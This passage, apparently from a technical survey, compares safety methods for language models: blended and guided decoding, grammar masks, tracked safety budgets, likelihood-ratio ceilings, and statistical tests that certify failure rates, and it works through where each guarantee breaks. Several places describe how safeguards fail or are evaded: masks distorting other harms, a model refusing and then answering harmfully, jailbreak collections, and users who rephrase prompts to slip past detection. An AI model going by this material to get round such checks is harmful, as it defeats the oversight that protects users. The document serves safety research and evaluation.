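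Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured a related trade-off with AlignBeam, which blends the probabilities of two models instead of adding a reward. It is meant to restore safe behaviour in models that lost it through fine-tuning or never had safety training. For the first few tokens, usually six, a candidate's score is α times its probability under a small safety-trained model plus 1 − α times its probability under the main model. The main model then finishes the response alone. The system generates three responses this way, and a small judge model picks the least harmful.

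The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused requests at different values of α. The harmful requests come from two standard collections. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and XSTest mixes harmless and harmful ones.

| Safety weight α | Harmful requests refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.6% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.10 | 38.0% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
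| 0.25 | 75.8% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| 0.50 | 91.0% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.75 | 90.4% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

Refusals of harmful requests stop increasing once α reaches about 0.5, probably because the decoder always takes the highest-scoring candidate after the first token. If the safety-trained model gives a refusing token a probability of 0.9, the main model gives a complying token 0.6, and each gives the other's token almost nothing, the refusing token scores higher at any α above 0.4, and raising α further doesn't change the choice.

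The increase in mistaken refusals is less certain. In the main experiment, also at α = 0.5, the refusal rate on XSTest was 40.0% instead of 24.4%. Both rates appear to cover all 450 XSTest prompts, 200 of which are harmful, so some of these refusals are correct.

The method also counts any response with a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, which exaggerates the improvement. A separate judge model rated 51.7% of the original model's responses to the harmful requests harmless, partly because many were incoherent. It rated 96.7% of the responses harmless with AlignBeam.

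Blending only the opening tokens leaves the rest of the response unprotected. A mathematics model sometimes refused and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the blending to 20 tokens for that model. On WildJailbreak, a collection of longer and more elaborate attacks, the refusal rate rose only from 13.3% to 19.7%. The sweep can help choose α for known attacks, but it does not bound the failure rate against others.

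### Calibrating the penalty on sample prompts

LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), the guided-decoding method of Chittepu and colleagues, chooses λ from a cost limit instead of by hand. It uses the same formula for the best policy at a fixed λ as Lagrangian training does. Developers sample several responses to each calibration prompt from the frozen model, score them with the reward and cost models, and weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β). For each prompt, the weighted average cost estimates the best policy's cost at that λ. Averaged over prompts, this estimate never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the λ that meets the limit.

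Suppose, as in the Lagrangian example, that 10% of the model's responses to a prompt are unsafe. Each unsafe response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the rest score 0 on both. With β = 0.5 and a limit of 1%, a representative sample gives the same multiplier as in that example, λ = 2.2. But if the sample contains no unsafe responses, the estimated cost is zero and the search returns λ = 0, so rare failures are not penalized.

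Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated λ, but its constants are impractically large. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 0.5, and the search covers λ from 0 to 3, reducing just one of the error terms to 0.01 takes more than 10³¹ responses per prompt.

Developers can then use r − λc as the score in an existing decoder. Chittepu and colleagues call the token-by-token version a heuristic. The exact probability of the next token depends on the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over every possible continuation of the response, and there are too many continuations to compute it. Token-level decoders score the unfinished text instead, so λ no longer corresponds to a known average cost.

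They describe λ as exact for methods that score whole responses, such as best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is too strong, because best-of-N only approximates the policy in the formula. In the same example with N = 16, if λ is below 1, the decoder chooses an unsafe response whenever one is available, which is 81% of the time. If λ is above 1, it does so only when all 16 are unsafe, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. No λ gives a rate near 1%, except λ = 1 with a suitable tie-breaking rule.

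Real scores vary more smoothly. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the average cost of best-of-N responses fell gradually as λ rose, and the calibrated value was close to the point where the cost met the limit. However, a GPT-4o-mini judge rated the Llama responses similarly at λ = 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to rate helpful responses as harmless too. The learned cost could also have fallen by more than the actual harm did.

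Calibration also assumes that users send prompts like those in the calibration set. As a precaution, the researchers suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the calibration set and using one of the higher values, but they prove nothing about this procedure.

### Hard masks

A hard mask adds minus infinity to the score of every forbidden token, which no finite performance weight can offset.

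Every finished output is valid if the mask permits a token only when the text can still become a valid output after it, and permits the response to end only when the text is already valid. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a decoder sound if all its finished outputs are valid, and complete if it also returns every valid output with positive probability.

In *GrammarRL* (2026), the masked decoder is itself the policy that reinforcement learning trains, so training for performance leaves the guarantee intact.

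A mask that blocks a list of dangerous words does not block a paraphrase, so masks suit rules that a program can check on unfinished text, such as which commands an agent may issue.

### How masking distorts the remaining probabilities

Masking token by token can produce a different mix of responses from generating without a mask and discarding the invalid ones. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1 at the start of a response, and the mask permits both. With the mask, A would still start 90% of responses. Now suppose that without the mask, the model would reach a valid ending 1% of the time after A and every time after B. Of 1,000 unmasked responses, 900 would start with A, and 9 of those would be valid, as would all 100 that start with B. After the invalid responses were discarded, A would start 9 of the remaining 109, or about 8%.

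The mask checks only that some valid ending exists after A, so it leaves A's probability at 90%. It then forces the model into a valid ending that it would rarely have chosen.

This distortion can make other kinds of harm more common. Suppose the mask's rule allows deleting a database table, and every valid ending after A does so. The unmasked model deletes a table in 0.9% of its responses, and the masked one does so in 90%. Masking therefore multiplies the probability of a deletion by 100, whereas discarding invalid responses would multiply the probability of every valid response by 1/0.109, or about 9.2. Because a mask can enforce one rule perfectly while invalidating a bound on a different harm, developers need to measure other harms again with the mask on.

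Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Parser Already Knows* that the exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by its chance of leading to a valid ending. In the example, this gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and B a weight of 0.1 × 1, so A gets the correct 8%. Calculating these chances exactly is again intractable, so they train a small model to estimate them from the candidate token and the state of the program that checks the grammar. They train it on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar.

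On average, this correction cut the KL divergence from the exact distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under plain masking, and decoding took at most 1.25 times as long. The mask still applies, so every finished output remains valid. But a small average divergence does not rule out a large increase in a rare harm.

Another remedy is backtracking, which *AdapTrack* (2025) uses to return to an earlier token when the mask blocks a continuation to which the model gave high probability. Developers can also sample without a mask until a valid output appears, which gives exactly the model's own distribution over valid outputs. This takes about nine attempts on average in the example, but far more when valid outputs are rare. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that commercial and open-source tools widely use plain masking because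 it is simple, despite the distortion.

### When masks reduce quality

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied how masks affect code quality. Their first mask enforced TypeScript's syntax and type rules but did not support some valid features, such as calling a function before defining it. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen-2.5-32B's programs for 159 programming problems passed all the tests 82.3% of the time without the mask and 72.3% with it. The other five models also did better without the mask at that setting.

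The missing features explain much of the loss. The official compiler accepted 4,231 of the programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the mask, but the mask's type checker rejected 982 of them. One of these programs called a function named isPalindrome before defining it. With the mask on, the model wrote "is" before the mask blocked the rest of the name, so it completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

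The researchers then used TOML, a format for configuration files, because a grammar can describe its whole syntax. They also tested a version of the grammar that forbade the optional space before an equals sign. This ban does not limit what a TOML file can express. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | Space before "=" forbidden |
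|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors. Forbidding the space barely affected Qwen-2.5-32B, but it made the 80-billion-parameter model run out of time or tokens on 97% of its attempts. Developers therefore can't judge how much a mask will reduce a model's performance from how trivial the forbidden text looks, and a safety mask that blocks some harmless wording could do similar harm.

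The complete grammar also missed some errors. TOML forbids defining the same key twice in a file, but the grammar could not express this rule. Without the mask, 102 of the 1,000 files Qwen-2.5-32B wrote were invalid, and 66 of those had conflicting keys. With the mask, 6.6% of its files were still invalid.

Training a model to write programs that the mask accepts recovers some of the lost quality. This training raised Qwen-2.5-32B's success rate on the TypeScript problems with the mask from 72.3% to 77.6%, compared with 82.0% without the mask.

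If the decoder always picks the most probable permitted token, a mask doesn't change outputs that already follow its rule. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that, in this case, masked and unmasked decoding agree up to the first token the mask rejects. The loss of quality therefore depends on how often the unmasked output breaks the rule.

### Dead ends

A masked decoder can also become unable to finish within its token limit. For example, the text may need five closing brackets, each a separate token, when only three tokens remain. In the TypeScript tests at the lowest randomness setting, masked Gemma-2-2B ran out of tokens on 3.4% of attempts and out of time on another 3.0%. Without the mask, the rates were 0.1% and zero. The soundness guarantee covers only finished outputs, so it doesn't hold for a system that releases truncated text.

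The mask can avoid dead ends by taking the token limit into account. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a mask that works backwards from the valid endings and permits a token only if one of them is reachable in the remaining steps. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* describes a decoder that keeps one complete, verified continuation in reserve. At each step the decoder either follows that continuation or switches to another verified one, so it can always finish.

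### Tracked safety budgets

A tracked budget suits harms that accumulate over a response and have no simple list of forbidden tokens. InferenceGuard, the system of Ji and colleagues, includes the remaining safety budget z in the decoder's state. The budget starts at the constraint level d, and after each token it becomes

new z = (z − c)/γ,

where c is the cost of that token given the text so far and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, this is simple subtraction. If the budget is 10 and the response has already cost 7, a token that costs 2 leaves 1, while a token that costs 5 takes the budget below zero.

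The decoder's objective assigns an infinite penalty whenever z is zero or less and otherwise counts only performance. An additive penalty, by contrast, applies to every unit of cost even when the response is well within its budget. The decoder's objective requires nonnegative costs, because a later negative cost could otherwise bring an over-budget response back within the limit.

The safety theorem follows from the infinite penalty. If responses that break the budget had positive probability, the average penalty would be infinite, so a policy with a finite average penalty stays within the budget with probability 1. By contrast, a limit of 10 on the average safety cost would permit a policy with a cost of 1,000 on 1% of its responses and zero on the rest.

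The theorem assumes that some policy has a finite average penalty, which requires at least one acceptable response for each prompt. In practice, Ji and colleagues replace infinity with a large number n. If the performance term lies between 0 and B, any n above B is enough for an exact optimum, because every response within the budget then scores better than every response outside it. If performance has no upper limit, a finite n can fail in the same way as an additive penalty.

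InferenceGuard's search only approximates the theorem's optimal policy. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and extends those. A small critic network uses the model's internal state to predict whether each response will finish within the budget and how well it will perform. If no continuation looks safe, the system tries again and avoids the tokens from the failed attempts. After the last permitted attempt, it keeps the best continuations even if they are over budget. Holding a pre-checked refusal in reserve, like the verified continuation in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, would prevent this, but only for harm that the cost model can measure.

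Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with best-of-N and with beam search, which repeatedly extends the most promising partial responses. They tested two versions of each alternative, one with a fixed penalty on cost and one with a tracked budget. A response counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10.

| Decoder | Alpaca-7B: safe | Alpaca-7B: reward | Beaver-7B-v3: safe | Beaver-7B-v3: reward |
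|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best of 200, fixed penalty | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best of 200, tracked budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, fixed penalty | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, tracked budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

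In each pair, the tracked budget gave more safe responses and a higher reward than the fixed penalty. On Alpaca-7B, beam search with the fixed penalty had a lower average cost than with the tracked budget (−1.02 against 0.64) but produced fewer safe responses.

Tracking alone does not explain InferenceGuard's results on Alpaca-7B, since beam search with the same budget produced only 58.9% safe responses. Most of the further improvement probably comes from retrying after a failed search. Retrying is slow, and InferenceGuard with the critic took 71 seconds per response, compared with 1.1 seconds for the original model.

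A safety budget does little to help a decoder that evaluates only one token at a time. Ji and colleagues added a budget to two such methods and found it ineffective, because the penalty has no effect until the budget runs out, and by then it is too late to fix the response.

The evidence for safety depends on the same learned cost model that guided the search. Searching through many candidates can favour responses whose harm the model underestimates, so a safety score of 100% from that model does not rule them out. The negative average costs also mean that the model gives some text negative scores. Unless the decoder clips those scores at zero, the experiments do not meet the theorem's assumption about costs.

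### A budget for departures from a safe model

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) instead tracks how far the decoder departs from a trusted safe model, which requires no cost model. The decoder follows the safe model but has a total budget of K nats for departures. At each step, it finds the largest ratio, over all possible next tokens, of its own probability to the safe model's, and subtracts the logarithm of that ratio from the budget. A response's log likelihood ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so it can't exceed the total subtracted, which is at most K. No response can therefore be more than exp(K) times as likely as under the safe model.

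Unused allowance carries over to later tokens. Suppose K is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, spread evenly over 500 tokens, which gives 0.0046 nats per token. If the decoder copies the safe model exactly for 99 tokens, it has about 0.46 nats available for the next one, enough to make a token 1.6 times as likely. (The full method also deducts an amount that depends on the prompt.)

With this K, failures can be at most ten times as common as under the safe model, however strongly the performance term rewards them. The method was designed to reduce copyright risk, but the bound applies to any harm that the safe model rarely causes. Unlike InferenceGuard's theorem, the bound does not require the decoder to find an optimum, because the decoder can enforce the limit at every step. However, the output must stay close to the safe model even where a more capable model would do better. Prinster and colleagues'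 random rejection enforces the same kind of bound on whole responses.

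## Safety tests and calibration applied to the finished model

Developers can also measure how often the finished model does harm. If the test data played no part in training, this test is valid for any trade-off weight between safety and performance. A poor weight can still produce a model that fails the test, or one that passes but is unhelpful.

The weight also affects how likely a passing model is to be safe, because the test only limits the share of unsafe models that pass. Suppose a model over the cost limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If a bad weight produces 100 models that are all slightly over the limit, about five may pass, and every model that passes will be unsafe.

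### How many trials a safety claim needs

In the simplest test, developers run n independent trials and pass the model only if none of them fails. A model with failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if no trial fails, developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

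Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and they credit it to Hanley. The rule works well for n above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require it for side effects that no trial participant had.

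For a language model, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of 0.1%, and a claim of one in a million needs about three million. These numbers are enough to reject unsafe models, but they also reject many acceptable ones. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, fails at least once in 3,000 trials 78% of the time. A larger test that permits a few failures gives such a model a better chance:

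| Failures permitted | Trials needed to certify 0.1% | Chance that a model with a 0.05% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

Developers must fix both numbers before the test. Otherwise they could keep adding trials until a lucky run of results brought the model under the limit. They also need a correction if they test several models on the same data.

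The rule assumes that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) develops conservative methods for software whose test runs may be correlated. With language models, correlation often comes from reusing prompts. Suppose developers sample 30 responses to each of 100 prompts, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the prompt. The 3,000 responses then contain about as much information as 100 independent ones, so the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

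### HC-RLHF from training to the safety test

HC-RLHF, by Chittepu and colleagues, applies a safety test to a model's average cost. Like Safe RLHF, it uses separate reward and cost models and a Lagrange multiplier, but it reserves some of the prompts for the test.

A model that only just met the limit in training would often fail the later test, so they train against a pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d.

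Here K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of reserved prompts, and t is about 1.3 for 90% confidence. If B is 128 and m is 4,000, K is about 0.5, so the average cost must be about half a standard deviation below the limit. The factors 4 and 2 are tuning choices that affect how often a candidate passes and how helpful it is, but not whether the test is valid.

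In the safety test, the candidate answers the reserved prompts and the cost model scores its answers. The procedure then computes

upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation of cost)/√m.

The candidate passes if this bound is at most the limit d. With m = 4,000 and a standard deviation of 5, the margin is about 0.1. If the limit is 0, a candidate with an average cost of −0.2 therefore passes, and one with −0.05 fails. When a candidate fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe under the theorem. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that developers might then return to the base model, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover that model.

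The method was applied to Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with δ set to 10% (90% confidence). The guarantee was checked by running the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, each time with a training set of 1,000 examples. All 30 candidates passed the test, and all met the limit on a large separate dataset.

By the 3/n rule, 30 runs without a failure show only that the procedure returns an unsafe model at most about 10% of the time, which barely confirms the guaranteed rate. The runs also resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Because every candidate was safe, the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

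In another experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF at cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but there was only one run at each limit. A GPT-4o-mini judge also compared the two methods' Llama models on 100 prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF response less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29. It rated the same model's response more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, so the pessimistic constraint did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

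The formula for the upper bound comes from Student's t-test, which assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed. This assumption is reasonable for 4,000 smoothly varying scores but not for rare failures with a cost of 0 or 1. Suppose the limit is one failure in 20,000 and the model's true rate is one in 10,000. Then 67% of samples of 4,000 responses contain no failures. In those samples, the standard deviation and the upper bound are both zero, so the model passes. The chance of wrongly passing this model is therefore at least 67% instead of 10%.

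Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It requires only a known range for the costs, but for 4,000 trials with costs between 0 and 1, it adds 1.7 percentage points to the observed average, however rare the failures are. If every cost is either 0 or 1, an exact calculation is also valid and gives a much tighter bound, about 0.06% at the same confidence level when there are no failures in 4,000 trials.

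### From a risk limit to a likelihood-ratio ceiling

HC-RLHF can only accept or reject a candidate. Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, instead holds a risky policy back so that it meets the limit. Developers supply a safe policy, an optimised policy, a record of the safe policy's responses and their costs, and a limit d on the expected cost. The method combines the two policies by capping each response's probability:

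combined probability ∝ min(optimised probability, M × safe probability).

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. The table shows an example with three possible responses and M = 3.

| Response | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Improved | 9% | 50% | 45% |
| Harmful | 1% | 20% | 5% |

The cap leaves 30%, 27% and 3%, which add up to 60%, so each is divided by 60% to give the last column. This rescaling makes the harmful response five times as likely as under the safe policy, not three. The bound on rare failures, as a multiple of the safe policy's rate, is therefore M divided by the total that remains after capping.

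The system can produce responses without calculating that total. It draws a response from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability M × safe probability/optimised probability, capped at 1. If it rejects the response, it draws again. In the example, it keeps every ordinary response, 54% of improved ones and 15% of harmful ones, and needs 1.7 draws on average.

To choose M, the permitted departure from the safe policy, developers reweight the safe policy's recorded responses by how much more or less likely each is under the combined policy. If 10 of 1,000 recorded responses were harmful, and harmful responses are five times as likely under the combined policy, the estimated risk is 5%. Developers can calculate this before any user sees the combined policy, because they know the probability of every recorded response under both policies. They can therefore set M directly from a risk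 limit. With a KL coefficient or a trade-off weight, they would have to train and test several models to learn the risk at each setting.

Conformal Policy Control starts from the smallest M and stops as soon as the estimated risk exceeds the limit, even if some larger M looks acceptable, because picking the largest M with an acceptable estimate would favour values whose risk the data happen to underestimate. It also adds an imaginary response with the highest possible cost and the largest weight. In the example with a limit of 5%, this lowers M from 3 to about 2.5, and the true risk is 4.6%. With less evidence, the policy stays closer to the safe one. If the record contains only 100 responses, one of them harmful, M falls to about 1.0 and the risk to 2.6%.

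The guarantee holds for a finite sample. If costs lie between 0 and B, then

expected cost ≤ d + max(d, B − d) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in M when a different example replaces one of those in the calibration data. With d = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5.95%.

The theorem assumes that the safe policy meets the limit, that the prompt distribution stays the same, that some M passes the calibration check, and that no policy gives zero probability to a response another can produce. It assumes nothing about how developers trained the optimised policy. If they chose a poor weight, the combined policy is less useful, but the bound still holds. The exact reweighting takes too much computation when the record comes from several rounds of policies, so Prinster and colleagues approximate it. The theorem does not cover the approximation error.

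The bound also limits only the average risk over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, and they have just one. In the three-response example, about one set of 1,000 responses in 15 contains five or fewer harmful ones. With five harmful responses, the method sets M to about 7, and the true risk is 8.1%. With 15, it sets M to about 1.4, and the risk is 3.2%. The average over all sets is about 5%, as guaranteed, but developers with an unlucky set would release a policy well over the limit. They can reduce this danger by testing the combined policy on new data before release.

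### Medical answers and synthetic molecules

Prinster and colleagues tested a companion method on medical questions that chooses a confidence threshold instead of a likelihood-ratio ceiling. The system deletes claims whose confidence scores fall below the threshold, and the limit applies to the share of remaining claims that are false. The test used existing data in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered nearly 5,000 questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer.

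A higher confidence threshold does not always reduce the share of remaining claims that are false. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and two true claims with confidences of 0.5 and 0.6. At a threshold of 0.4, a third of the remaining claims are false, but at 0.7 only the false claim remains. Standard conformal risk control assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss, so its guarantee does not apply here. The companion method starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the estimated loss exceeds the limit.

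For limits from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept the average share of false claims at or below the limit and retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives. These results, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, show that the calibration works, but which claims count as false depends on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgement.

The molecular-design experiment did use likelihood-ratio ceilings. Its molecules were synthetic sequences of 32 symbols. A sequence scored well if it contained certain patterns. Sequences with a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols were infeasible, and represented molecules that a laboratory could not produce. The safe policy was a small language model trained on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, and the researchers optimised it further over 20 rounds.

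Without a limit on infeasible sequences, their share quickly rose above 80%. Adjusting the limit let the researchers control that share. Limits above 60% also gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. Because these limits are loose, the improvement is evidence about efficient search, not strict safety.

Another experiment shows the advantage of stating a risk limit directly. The task was to find the best point on a two-dimensional surface with unknown forbidden regions, with violations limited to 40%. A standard search method exceeded the limit at all three randomness settings. Adding Conformal Policy Control kept violations below 40% at all three, with similar or better results.

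### Changed prompts and users who adapt

A test result applies to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on 20% of requests of a certain kind, and these requests make up 0.1% of the test prompts. These failures add 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If such requests grow to 5% of use, they add one percentage point, although the model has not changed.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of prompts, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes in the distribution and recalibrating when they occur. Until then, their ceiling still gives some protection, because it limits how far the model can depart from the safe policy on each prompt, however common that prompt is. But the safe policy may fail more often on the new prompts.

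Users who adapt their prompts to the model's responses are a harder problem. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt has a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt, in which case a user who tries one prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. It could also mean that one prompt in 1,000 always fails, and a user who finds such a prompt can reuse it and share it. Testing more random prompts would measure the average more precisely but would not limit what such a user can achieve. Developers need separate tests in which attackers can adapt, and the results of those tests depend on the attackers' skill and effort.

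### Harm that the cost model misses

HC-RLHF certifies the cost model's average score, so how well the certificate reflects actual harm depends on that model's accuracy. Pandit and colleagues asked an expert to check 94 responses that the Safe RLHF cost model had marked as safe. The expert judged eight of them (8.5%) unsafe, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%. An error rate anywhere in that range would make a 0.1% certificate on the cost model's labels nearly meaningless as a measure of harm.

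Another difficulty is that the training data does not determine the zero point of the cost scale. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons of which response is more harmful, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so an average cost below zero does not by itself mean that most responses are safe.

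To make a claim about harm itself, developers need people to judge a random sample of the model's responses. If the judges find no harm in 3,000 independent responses, the 3/n rule bounds the rate of harmful responses at 0.1%, assuming the judges made no mistakes. Developers can collect millions of automatic scores, but these cannot replace human judgements unless developers also bound how often the cost model misses harm.

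### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because it would take far too many tests. Language models are easier to test in bulk, but they have far more users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that typical evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Even a certified failure rate of one in a million would allow 1,000 failures per billion queries.

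Conformal Policy Control also needs a very large sample for rare harms. Its imaginary response has at least average weight, so with n calibration examples, that response adds at least 1/(n + 1) to the estimated risk if the maximum loss is 1. For a risk limit of one in a million, the method therefore needs about a million examples before it permits any departure from the safe policy, and about ten million before it permits a response to become ten times as likely. The stability term also weakens the guarantee, since an ε of 0.01 raises the guaranteed risk limit by almost a percentage point.

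Developers can set a fixed ceiling on the likelihood ratio without such a sample, but they then need other evidence that the safe policy rarely fails, such as a long deployment record or a mask that makes the failure impossible.

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from smaller tests. For each query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful output, which can be slightly above zero even if the model refuses every time they sample it. For a specific output, they can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries, assuming that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries.

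For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000.

One method for forecasting how likely a model is to behave dangerously was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. Its forecasts of the highest probability of such behaviour were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the ten riskiest queries vary from one test set to another. Such forecasts can help developers find and fix dangerous behaviour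 before release, but they do not set an upper bound on its probability.

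## Choosing the weight and reporting it

A test can reject an unsafe model, but developers still need a weight that produces a model worth testing. Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should first decide whether safety is a requirement or a preference. A requirement sets a threshold that the model must meet no matter how much performance it loses, while a preference can be traded off against other goals. They recommend constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences.

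Most assistants need to meet requirements, such as giving no usable instructions for making a nerve agent, as well as preferences, such as using a gentle tone. If developers combine the two in one safety score, a gentle tone can compensate for dangerous content, so each requirement needs its own score.

### The case against hiding a requirement in a weight

If a requirement enters training only as a penalty, developers can relax it by lowering the weight, and the change looks like ordinary tuning. Raising a constraint level from 0.1% to 0.5% also relaxes the requirement, but anyone who compares the two specifications can see the change. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must have no fairness gap. Its developers accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy and then evaluate the classifier by accuracy alone, so they never report the gap.

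Weights also take longer to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its connections to remain active. They penalised active connections and searched for a suitable weight for the penalty. The first two runs, at weights of 0.001 and 1, left 84.5% and 25.3% of connections active. Each of the next five runs used the weight halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the two closest weights that had given results on either side of 50%. These runs left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5% of connections active.

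The seventh run was slightly over the limit but counted as a success because it came within one percentage point of the target. That tolerance is harmless for a limit on network size, but with a limit of 0.1% on dangerous answers it would allow a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the limit. All seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, so the experiment shows how many training runs the search takes, but not how it affects performance. A run of this kind took about eight minutes, but seven full training runs of a large language model would be very expensive.

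Ramirez and colleagues also discuss the case for fixed penalties. A penalty gives developers a single loss to minimise with their usual tools, and moderate tuning often produces an acceptable result. A penalty is also the better choice when no threshold is meaningful, because a constraint would then draw an unjustified sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable models. In constrained training, noisy cost estimates can make the multiplier oscillate, and a model that meets the limit on training data may violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a fixed penalty doesn't remove these difficulties, because its results may not carry over to new data either, and someone still has to find the weight.

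The accountability argument is strongest when developers don't state the constraint level. Developers who prefer a fixed weight can answer most of it by publishing a limit before training and testing the finished model against it. But a Lagrange multiplier adds little accountability if the limit is a number such as −3 on a cost model's arbitrary scale, because outsiders can't tell how much harm that permits.

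### From a limit to a tested model

The first step is to state the constraint level in units of harm, such as "at most one response in 1,000 gives usable help with serious harm, with 95% confidence", and to describe the prompts and who judges the responses. Developers can derive the limit from the number of incidents they would tolerate. At a million requests a day, a maximum of ten incidents a day means a limit of one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a model meets that limit takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If developers cannot run that many trials, they should know before training that they will need other evidence.

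The next step is to bound the reward, which also suggests a range of weights to try. Suppose performance lies between 0 and 1 and a harmful response carries a penalty of 1, multiplied by the weight λ. At λ = 1, one harmful response cancels the largest possible gain in performance. At λ = 1,000, the general bound for fixed weights limits the added failure rate to 0.1% if training finds the exact optimum. Seven weights spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale cover this range: 1, 3.2, 10, 32, 100, 320 and 1,000.

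A short Lagrangian run, LARA's calibration for decoders, or the correlation-based method of Laidlaw and colleagues can also provide a starting weight. All of these depend on samples that may contain no serious failures, so the weight still needs testing.

Developers then train a model at each weight and test it on selection data, which are prompts not used in training. They discard the models that fail too often and choose the most capable of the rest. The cut-off should be stricter than the limit itself, because a model close to the limit will probably fail the final test. If the final test allows five failures in 10,500 trials, lowering a model's true failure rate from 0.05% to 0.03% raises its chance of passing from 57% to about 90%. It is also worth retraining models at the most promising weights with different random seeds, since the hybrid-vehicle experiment of Rownak and colleagues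 gave quite different results at the same weight.

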